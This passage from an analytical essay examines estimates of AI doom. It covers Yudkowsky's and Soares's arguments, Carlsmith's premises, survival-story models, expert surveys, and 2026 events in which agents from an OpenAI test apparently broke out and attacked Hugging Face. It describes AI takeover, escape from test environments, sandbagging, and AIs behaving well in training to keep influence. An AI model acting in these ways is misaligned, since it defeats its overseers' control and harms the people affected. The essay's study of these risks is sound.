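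| Trustworthy command | Opponents of the very idea of alignment don't hold power | Everyone in command, including the board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
| Closure | Staff can keep discoveries secret, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and only those who need information get it |
| Security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without unusual effort, and it runs on computers cut off from outside networks |
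| Commitment to the common good | Leaders don't openly praise dictatorship | Leaders put not destroying humanity first and commit themselves to its long-run good |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AIs don't automatically obey | Someone able to invent deep new safety measures leads the technical work, with almost unlimited authority |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

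The emphasis on secrecy comes from Yudkowsky's expectation that, for at least a year, the leading project would have an AGI that it could not yet safely use to stop others. In that time, anyone who obtained the code could strip out the safeguards, run the AGI at full power and destroy the world. He also guessed that if a careful project leaked its main ideas, a rival could use them to build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labour.

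If Scher and colleagues are right that China is only about six months behind, no American company seems to have a two-year lead now. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's test environment was far from a sealed server room. Yudkowsky was mainly worried about spies getting in, but cutting the computers off from outside networks would also have kept the agents from getting out.

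The requirement for an alignment mindset is less useful as a measure of competence. Everyone on the project must expect alignment to be terribly hard, and in 2017 Yudkowsky thought that a project would essentially have to trust him or Soares to meet this requirement, though he did not rule out Christiano. A company whose leaders had studied the pessimists' case and rejected it for good reasons would not meet it. Some of the pessimists' distrust therefore follows from their technical beliefs, and treating it as a further reason for pessimism would be double counting. The other five requirements are mostly things an optimist could also want.

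### The lesson Soares drew from COVID-19

Many people hope that a warning shot, a disaster that humanity survives, would frighten the world into acting sensibly. Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, argues that the pandemic has already tested this hope. Early in 2021 he advised people in effective altruism to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. One goal was a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He reasoned that if campaigners could not get a ban after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions, they would not get governments to coordinate on AI.

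He considered biology by far the easier case. In his account, the only force behind the research was about half a dozen scientists who thought it was cool and might help, whereas enormous commercial interests favour rushing ahead with AI. By October 2022 he judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". He had some sympathy for the reply that their advisers were still junior and would have more influence in twenty years, but he doubted that sensible advisers make much difference.

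Commenters pointed out that governments have reacted strongly to other threats, such as the September 11 attacks and the Y2K computer bug, and that the American Nunn-Lugar programme helped secure the weapons of the former Soviet Union. One thought the response depends on factors such as whether decision-makers feel personally at risk and have a ready-made remedy. A defender of Soares replied that AGI is harder than any of these problems, so campaigners would have to get a government to do better than governments ever have, and that COVID was the closest test available. Kokotajlo saw one viable counterargument, that a government can handle one problem well and an easier one badly. That leaves some hope, perhaps 10 percent, since the pandemic is only one example.

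Another commenter suggested that a warning shot might persuade the AI companies even if governments did nothing, and that this could provide a couple more years. One reader's prediction market gave only a 7 percent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

### How the companies and the US government responded in 2026

A very similar event happened in July 2026. A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people soon signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,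 told reporters that his company had helped with the wording. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

This is evidence against Soares's view that warning shots change little, at least for experts' opinions, but it is weaker evidence about what experts will do. The signatories want the ability to slow down later, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also disagree among themselves, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

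The companies' record on the incident is mixed. OpenAI paused training, let in investigators and locked away the unreleased model. But Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI realized that its own test was responsible. Nolan also reports that several outside experts think the model may have reached the "critical" risk level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed whether the model reached that level, which makes the pledge hard for anyone else to enforce.

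The US government acted faster than the COVID argument would suggest. In the two months before the statement, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of a model. These interventions show that a government can hold back a leading model within weeks. But the administration acted with few published rules and little transparency, which falls short of the steady judgment Soares thinks the problem needs.

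### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. The company says an investigation found the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

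The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says the company told him it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals will discourage its staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

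OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers did, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The pessimists' own standards also conflict in this case. Yudkowsky's checklist includes tight control of information, while Soares wants the people who notice danger to have a lot of influence inside their organization. A company that enforces necessary secrecy can look much like one that punishes dissent to people outside it.

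### Why careful companies still race

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all slowed down together but no company can risk slowing down alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets 0. Each company gains 1 more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each ends up with 1 instead of 3. Sensible managers would make the same choice, so continued racing is stronger evidence that the companies lack an institution to coordinate them than that their managers are foolish.

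Now suppose both agree to slow down, and an inspector catches a cheat with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *F*. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

$$4 - qF < 3, \quad\text{or}\quad qF > 1.$$

If the penalty is 5, the inspector has to catch more than one cheat in five. Deterring cheating requires both a way to detect it and a penalty.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes something like this. He wrote in September that he had been convinced to slow down by the Hugging Face incident, which he thinks every company should treat as its own, and by how fast AI was helping to build its successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. In his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments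 would then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. That makes one company easier to check, but governments would have to impose penalties and check its rivals.

Legislation is slow to arrive. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wanted the law to go beyond President Trump's executive order on AI and require tests for dangers including loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, he proposed principles for a law that would include risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. These were still proposals when ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown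 calls, group says* (2026) described a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

Anthropic's own first step is small. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations might be enough to reach a dangerous level once AI fully takes over its own improvement. Six waiting periods would then add at most

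$$6 \times 14 = 84\ \text{days}.$$

Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and even one year would take 26 such periods. He calls the policy an experiment and a first small step, so it isn't his whole plan, but it is far less than what he says would help.

### How much competence would be enough?

Soares, posting as So8res, wrote in 2022 that one development could defeat his whole argument, namely humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. Competence matters so much to him because the same institutions would have to overcome nearly every obstacle. He doubts that a shock would make humanity more competent, and thinks the world usually settles into some even stranger state after one.

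His description of what has to go right suggests what he means by competence. The leading organization needs either several years without a serious rival or rivals who all hold back. Its managers have to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under time pressure, even when experts disagree. Its staff have to recognize warning signs and have enough standing to make the organization act on them. It must not leak its methods, and governments must not obstruct a project that could succeed.

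By this standard, the letter and Amodei's proposals count as preparation. Stronger evidence would be a company stopping at its own danger threshold before an accident forced it to, or rivals keeping an agreement for years that inspectors could verify. Researchers would also have to use the time gained to work on the problems that could prove fatal, including ones that are hard to publish on.

How far short the world falls depends on how hard alignment is. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of AI's builders and of the societies that govern it. Soares could agree with that. But Amodei also expects good choices to make AI safe, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that he asserts this without arguing for it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for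 the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. If a year or two of slowdown is enough, a few companies and one government might manage it, and the changes of 2026 are a reason for hope. If it takes many years, rival governments would have to cooperate for longer than their companies have held back so far.

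## How does the arithmetic reach 90 percent?

Suppose humanity faces three problems and has a 40 percent chance of solving each, independently of the others. If solving any one of them is enough to survive, the case for doom is conjunctive, because all three attempts must fail, and the chance of ruin is 0.6³, or about 22 percent. If humanity has to solve all three, the case is disjunctive, because any one failure is enough, and the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. Two people can therefore agree about how hard each problem is and still give very different estimates of the chance of ruin.

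### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power their makers never meant them to have. The report concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would do for them. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He makes a conjunctive case, giving each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

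| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Why it isn't higher |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | The technology may take longer |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialized systems that don't plan in this way may do the same jobs |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may work well, and tests should reveal many faults |
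| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents should come first, and companies have strong reasons to avoid large ones |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the world may respond |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A future run by AIs might still have some value |

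Multiplying them gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5\%.$$

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10 percent. He asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he assigned low and high probabilities to every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his own central estimate varied from 1 to 10 percent depending on his mood.

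In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates models this kind of uncertainty statistically and finds that it shifts the distribution of possible risks towards the low end. For example, if two premises are each equally likely to deserve 10 percent or 90 percent, independently of each other, the four equally likely products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Their average is 25 percent, the same as multiplying 50 percent by 50 percent, but three of the four are below 10 percent. Someone who has to name a single probability should still say 25 percent, so in this example the uncertainty makes a low risk more likely without reducing the estimate.

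The 2070 deadline explains little of the distance between Carlsmith and the pessimists. If we treat the first premise as certain, which AI progress since 2021 has made much more reasonable, the product rises only to about 8 percent. For six premises to multiply to 90 percent, they would have to average

$$0.9^{1/6} \approx 98.3\%.$$

Hardly anyone is that sure of six separate claims about the future, so a long conjunctive argument almost never reaches the pessimists' numbers.

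### The multiple-stage fallacy

The pessimists reply that a long list of premises tends to produce a low number whatever the truth is. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *the multiple stage fallacy* with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

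Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes with such lists. They judge the later stages by how things look today, instead of assuming that the earlier stages have already happened. If Trump had passed four stages, he was clearly a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, so the remaining two should have looked easier. People also forget that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome. Finally, they avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra stage pushes the result further below what it should be. Someone who should give six premises 95 percent each, for a total of 74 percent, will get 38 percent if they lower each one to 85.

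Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman answered that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier stages, and had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far likelier. He wanted to see how well the method had worked for people before anyone called it a fallacy. His request is reasonable, since Silver's forecast is only one case and Yudkowsky grants that a low initial estimate might not have been crazy.

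Carlsmith discusses the fallacy in his report. Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each is conditional on the earlier premises, so any error must lie in people's numbers or in the scenarios the premises omit. As a check, he redid the argument with only three premises, and again as an argument that humanity will be fine, and got a risk of about 5 percent each time. He doubts that this removed much bias, because he was already used to his first set of numbers. He also points out that a shorter list can hide necessary steps. But he accepts that his figure is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, for example if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident.

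### The same premises with Soares's numbers

Soares tried the three-premise version himself in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
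| Deployed misaligned systems take power from humanity on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | about 77% |

Soares thinks even 77 percent is too low, partly because his own quick figures probably didn't allow properly for the multiple-stage fallacy. But the fallacy can't explain most of the gap between him and Carlsmith, since they used the same three stages. Soares's product is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Timing accounts for a factor of 1.3, the difficulty of alignment for a factor of 2.7, and the last premise for a factor of 4.75. So they disagree most about whether misaligned systems, once deployed, would defeat everyone.

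One reason is that Soares doesn't expect an AI's power to rise smoothly with the quality of its thinking. In his view, an AI that has 90 percent worked out how its nanomachines will behave can't build machines with 90 percent of the impact. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then steadily improved. Soares granted that a partial understanding would let people do many impressive things, but said it would not let them "90%-save the world". Carlsmith's example suggests that people will see weaker versions of a dangerous ability first. How much they would learn from those versions is the same question that came up with the first critical try.

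Most of the survival probability in Soares's figures came from the possibility that humanity has more time than he expects. He would give much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

### Soares's three hurdles

In July 2022 Soares, posting as So8res, set out the disjunctive model behind his estimate of more than 90 percent. The things he says must go right for humanity to survive fall into three groups.

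- **The state of the world.** There has to be some way of using AI that keeps the world from being destroyed and that an early system could carry out while still being possible to align. A leading organization has to know of it, accept it, and have enough time to build and align the system.
- **Technical alignment.** Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of this work without a real AGI to study. Their work also has to be central to how developers build AGI.
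- **Conduct inside the leading organizations.** The teams that first get AGI have to care about alignment in the right way, avoid splitting up, and show the judgment and secrecy that Soares counts as competence.

If humanity has an independent 40 percent chance of clearing each hurdle, the chance of ruin is 94 percent, as calculated earlier. So a person can reach the pessimists' figure while making only moderate judgments about each hurdle.

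That should make us suspicious, because anyone who slightly overestimates the chance of each failure, and lists enough failures, will make the final outcome look almost certain. The Effective Altruism Forum user TFD describes this error in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* as the reverse of Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy. With ten independent hurdles, for instance, lowering the chance of clearing each from 95 to 80 percent raises the chance of ruin from 40 to 89 percent. TFD adds that people rarely write out the calculation and just say that the case is disjunctive, which makes the overestimate hard to see.

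Soares foresaw a related objection, that the probabilities he was multiplying are probably correlated. He agreed that they are, because humanity's competence affects its chance of clearing each hurdle.

### How correlation changes the result

Let *c* be the chance that the world is competent, *a* the chance that a competent world clears any one hurdle, and *b* the chance that an incompetent world does. With three hurdles that are otherwise independent,

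$$P(\text{ruin}) = 1 - \left[c\,a^{3} + (1-c)\,b^{3}\right].$$

Suppose *c* is 0.3, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.186. The average chance of clearing each hurdle is still 0.4, because 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.186 ≈ 0.4. But the chance of ruin is now

$$1 - \left[0.3 \times 0.9^{3} + 0.7 \times 0.186^{3}\right] \approx 78\%.$$

The probability of doom has fallen from 94 percent, although no hurdle has become easier on average. Yudkowsky gave the reason when he wrote about Trump. If humanity clears one hurdle, we should raise our estimate that the world is competent from 30 percent to about 68 percent, and our estimate of humanity's chance of clearing the next one from 40 percent to about 67 percent.

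If the chance of competence is 5 percent, the chance of ruin rises to about 96 percent. The average chance of clearing each hurdle also drops to about 22 percent, so this assumption is more pessimistic about every hurdle as well as about the connection between them. With these values of *a* and *b*, the chance of ruin is 90 percent when *c* is about 13 percent.

Soares notes that the correlation limits how high his estimate of doom can go. He writes that however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival can't fall below the probability that he is "simply wrong about humanity's (future) competence." Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the world is competent enough to clear every hurdle, and the average chance of clearing each one is still 40 percent. The chance of ruin is then about 70 percent with either three hurdles or ten, whereas ten independent hurdles would give 99.99 percent.

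This floor is exact only if a competent world would clear every hurdle. A world that cleared each one with probability 0.9 would get past ten of them only about a third of the time. But if we take Soares at his word, an estimate above 90 percent requires him to put the chance that he is wrong about competence below 10 percent. That confidence has to come from evidence about how companies and governments behave, not from listing more hurdles, and in 2026 that evidence pointed in both directions.

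The blogger titotal, commenting on the post, pointed out that it assumes an early rogue AI would defeat us, without listing this as a step. If failing a hurdle led to ruin only 80 percent of the time, a 96 percent chance of failing one would give a 77 percent chance of ruin. Rob Bensinger answered that human reasoning is poor enough for AI to surpass it easily. People can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads in under a second, and an AI that could hold a hundred complex mathematical structures in mind at once would probably find whole fields of science that we have missed. This is a good reason to expect AI to outthink people, but defeating us also depends on the defences and other AI systems it faces, so that step should have its own probability.

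### Does survival need every hurdle?

Soares also admits that the hurdles can partly replace each other. A good enough technical solution, for example, might make up for poor coordination between countries or poor conduct inside a company. To see how much this could matter, suppose that solving technical alignment is enough by itself to save humanity, and that clearing the other two hurdles together is also enough. With an independent 40 percent chance at each hurdle, the chance of ruin is

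$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.4^{2}) \approx 50\%.$$

This is an extreme assumption, but it shows that Soares needs reasons for thinking each hurdle is necessary as well as difficult.

*AI Survival Stories* (2026), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, treats survival entirely as a set of alternatives. It starts from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the premises must have failed, and the paper describes four ways this could happen. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying us. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable AIs that want to destroy us.

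They compare the stories to four biased coins. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives, and if it lands tails, humanity flips the next. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. Each story's chance of success therefore has to be estimated assuming the earlier ones have failed. They do this calculation for several imaginary people.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
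|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Even their pessimist's estimate is well short of 90 percent. Reaching 90 percent with four equally likely survival stories requires giving each one no more than about a 2.6 percent chance. The claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if someone built it is a little easier to reach, because it assumes that both plateau stories have failed. But a conditional estimate of 95 percent still requires giving alignment and oversight only about a 2.5 percent chance each.

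Cappelen and colleagues give reasons for doubting every story. Large amounts of money and talent are going into AI, which makes a technical plateau less likely, and no single country can stop the race by banning the research. Powerful AIs will probably have goals that conflict with ours. Oversight relies on people and equipment that sometimes fail, and small risks build up over the few thousand years they consider. For instance, a one in a thousand chance of destruction each year adds up to about 86 percent over two thousand years but only about 5 percent over fifty, so their estimates aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's for 2070.

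Their main conclusion is that the chance of destruction is at least about 5 percent. For example, someone who thinks a plateau has at most an 80 percent chance of saving us must give the other two stories a combined chance of more than 75 percent to get below 5 percent. This is a strong argument against near-certain optimism, but it gives little support to near-certain pessimism.

In *Defending Alignment*, a reply to the paper, Svarc points out that countries also have conflicting goals and seek power, which alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Like Carlsmith, he argues that a reason to seek power need not outweigh everything else an AI values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that countries deter one another because their strength is comparable, whereas humans may be unable to deter a far stronger AI. But they also say they never claimed that the chance of alignment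 is extremely low, which the pessimists' argument requires, only that alignment is well short of certain.

Competence matters in this model too. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that relationships between the layers of protection make doom likelier than the model first suggests to someone who has no idea how reliable each layer is. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is competent. If it is, each story has a 90 percent chance of working, and if not, each has a 10 percent chance. Each story still averages 50 percent, but the chance of destruction is

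$$0.5 \times 0.1^{4} + 0.5 \times 0.9^{4} \approx 33\%,$$

compared with 6.25 percent for the moderate optimist. The rule that Cappelen and colleagues use would give the same answer to anyone who followed it properly, because after three stories had failed, that person would be almost sure the world was incompetent and would expect the fourth to fail as well. Correlation therefore raises a conjunctive estimate and lowers a disjunctive one, so people who allow for it should end up closer together.

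### Could both methods be bounds?

The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests using the two approaches together. An argument like Carlsmith's covers one route to catastrophe and may miss others, so it gives a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, while a list of survival stories may leave out ways to survive, so it gives an upper bound. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

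Dung describes a neglected story in which there are many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story and agree in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend doesn't come, the reason will nearly always be on the list. The analogy is weak because we know from experience why friends miss parties, and we have no such experience of civilizations building superintelligence.

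Soares's model is open to the same error. His hurdles cover only the routes to survival he can foresee, so any route he has overlooked would lower his estimate. He seems well aware of this. According to the summary of his replies to Carlsmith, most of his hope for the future comes from a surprise he hasn't thought of. An estimate above 90 percent leaves less than 10 percent for all such surprises and for the chance that he is wrong about competence.

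## Do the beliefs come as a package in practice?

Soares reaches an estimate above 90 percent by combining beliefs about technology, companies and governments, but a person can hold some of these without the others. Someone can think humanity will get only one critical try and still expect it to succeed, or think alignment is very hard but trust governments to ban the technology. Specialists who have assessed the pessimists' claims individually generally accept some and reject others.

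### Two outlooks among AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) wanted to explain why one computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent while another, Yann LeCun, puts it at practically zero. Field asked 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, how strongly they agreed with nine statements drawn from objections that researchers had raised in earlier interviews.

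The answers formed two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" outlook tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" outlook tended to agree that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

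These clusters are loose because Field linked two beliefs whenever the correlation between them was at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Averages for each profession also show that people can share a premise and disagree about what follows from it. In this table, 1 means strong disagreement and 5 means strong agreement.

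| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The three groups nearly agree about self-preservation, which is close to what the pessimists mean by instrumental convergence. They disagree much more about whether an off switch would solve the problem. Academics and people in industry also doubt that existing methods lead to AGI, so some of them may share the pessimists' view of what an AGI would want but not expect anyone to build one soon.

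Overall, 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both. Holding both views is consistent but doesn't fit neatly into either outlook.

Field also found that sceptics knew less about AI safety. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

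The evidence for this is modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field directly tested the effect of reading by giving each participant one of four short texts, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

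Only about 10 percent of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, which could distort the results. If 400 of 1,000 experts were worried about AI, and 15 percent of them replied but only 7 percent of the others did, the survey would receive 60 worried answers and 42 unworried ones. The worried would then make up 59 percent of the sample instead of 40. Selection could also make the two outlooks look more distinct than they are, if people with strong and consistent opinions are more likely to reply. The sample contains only about ten safety researchers, and most of them came through a fellowship that Field also took part in.

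Field's survey shows that opinions about AI risk are loosely connected. It can't show who accepts the pessimists' whole case, because Field did not ask about the sharp left turn or the first critical try, or ask for a doom estimate.

### Eight researchers rate the list

In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated their agreement with all 43 points of Yudkowsky's list and published a summary, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The summary lists nine points that the team mostly accepted, four that it mostly rejected, and sixteen on which members disagreed. The results, roughly grouped by the five beliefs, are as follows.

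| Belief | How the raters responded |
|---|---|
| Sharp left turn | Divided over whether abilities will rise fast and break many safeguards at once |
| Capabilities generalize further than alignment | Divided |
| One critical try | Those who commented mostly agreed, but two called the claim misleading |
| Prosaic alignment will not do | Accepted that training can produce the wrong inner goals and that corrigibility is anti-natural; divided over whether developers can control what is inside a network |
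| Institutions are not competent enough | Divided over whether the world can cooperate to avoid AGI; rejected the claim that a surviving world would already have a plan |

The team also accepted that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, but mostly rejected the need for a pivotal act. The raters thought something has to end the period of greatest danger, but they objected to a few people ending it with a single drastic action. One thought an AGI would be better used to explain the risks or help people adopt stronger restrictions, and expected most of the world to oppose building a dangerously ambitious system.

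The raters mostly agreed with Yudkowsky about what a very advanced AI would be like, but disagreed with him and with each other about what people could do before one exists. Those disagreements would allow a much lower doom estimate.

The ratings probably make the team look more pessimistic than it was. People often agreed with a point as written but disagreed about how much it matters for the risk, and the summary acknowledges that two separate scores would have been better. One rater agreed that corrigibility is anti-natural to an AI that reasons purely about outcomes but denied that every AI tends to become like that. Another agreed that a system with sufficiently high abilities would take over, but remarked that the claim depends heavily on the words "sufficiently high".

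The published tables also can't show whether individual raters hold these beliefs together. To keep the answers anonymous, the team sorted each row from agreement to disagreement, so a column does not represent a particular rater. If four people accept that capabilities generalize further and four accept that the world cannot cooperate, they could be the same four people or two entirely different groups.

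Eight people are also too few to say much about the field. Suppose exactly half of all alignment researchers accept a certain point. The chance that at least six out of eight chosen at random would accept it is

$$\frac{28 + 8 + 1}{256} \approx 14\%,$$

so a few of the apparent agreements could easily be luck. And these eight were colleagues at one company who had discussed the arguments together. In a later comment, the survey's organizer guessed that opinions on the team had stayed about the same or shifted somewhat towards disagreement. The organizer had hoped that other groups would repeat the exercise, but none seemed to have done so.

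### What Christiano accepts

Some of the DeepMind raters answered by pointing to Christiano, who had replied to the list two months earlier. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* contains 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, and the agreements cover much more of the pessimists' case than you might expect given his reputation as their leading critic.

Christiano agrees that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try. He thinks AIs could seize power in an abrupt coup, and that once AI has a large impact, the world might become unrecognizable within years or even months. He comes close to the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, because he thinks an AI learns an accurate model of the world more robustly than it learns a habit such as being nice. He also accepts that sufficiently capable AIs with very different motives would all behave well in training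 to preserve their influence. He doesn't trust institutions much more than the pessimists do. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a challenge like this, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence.

He mainly rejects the sharp left turn and the claim that people can learn little before the critical try. He argues that developers will keep training AIs as their intelligence gradually increases, so no method has to survive one drastic change. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long, because developers constantly train models to do impressive things, which selects against any model that deliberately underperforms. He expects that by the time an AI can design molecular machines, people will already have seen AIs do something slightly less impressive.

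Rejecting these two claims makes the others less frightening. Having only one try is much less dangerous after years of relevant practice. Christiano thinks it makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a smaller effect on the scientific one. He also thinks nobody yet knows how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky's confidence about its difficulty comes largely from his own work on it, but society has put very little effort into the problem. MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is therefore weak evidence that nobody can build a corrigible AI.

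Christiano gives no doom estimate in the essay, but he indicates that his would be far lower than Yudkowsky's. He says that restricting AI through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but that it still seems much more likely than Yudkowsky considers survival by any route.

Christiano's list shows that someone can accept many of these premises without expecting near-certain doom, but it doesn't show how many people do. The comments on his essay suggest that his position is fairly common among alignment researchers. One commenter had privately written down disagreements with Yudkowsky's list and found that about ten matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why the commenter had kept the list private, and whether people worry about how others will receive their disagreement until Christiano speaks first. If they do, published opinions are a poor guide to what people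 in a small field think.

The critics aren't fully independent of each other either. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one person wrote that the people who had out-predicted Yudkowsky were "basically just Paul" (Christiano). Another replied that several people had held these views, but admitted to agreeing with Christiano after seeing his arguments and said they would not have come up with all of them alone.

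### Do people disagree because they don't know the arguments?

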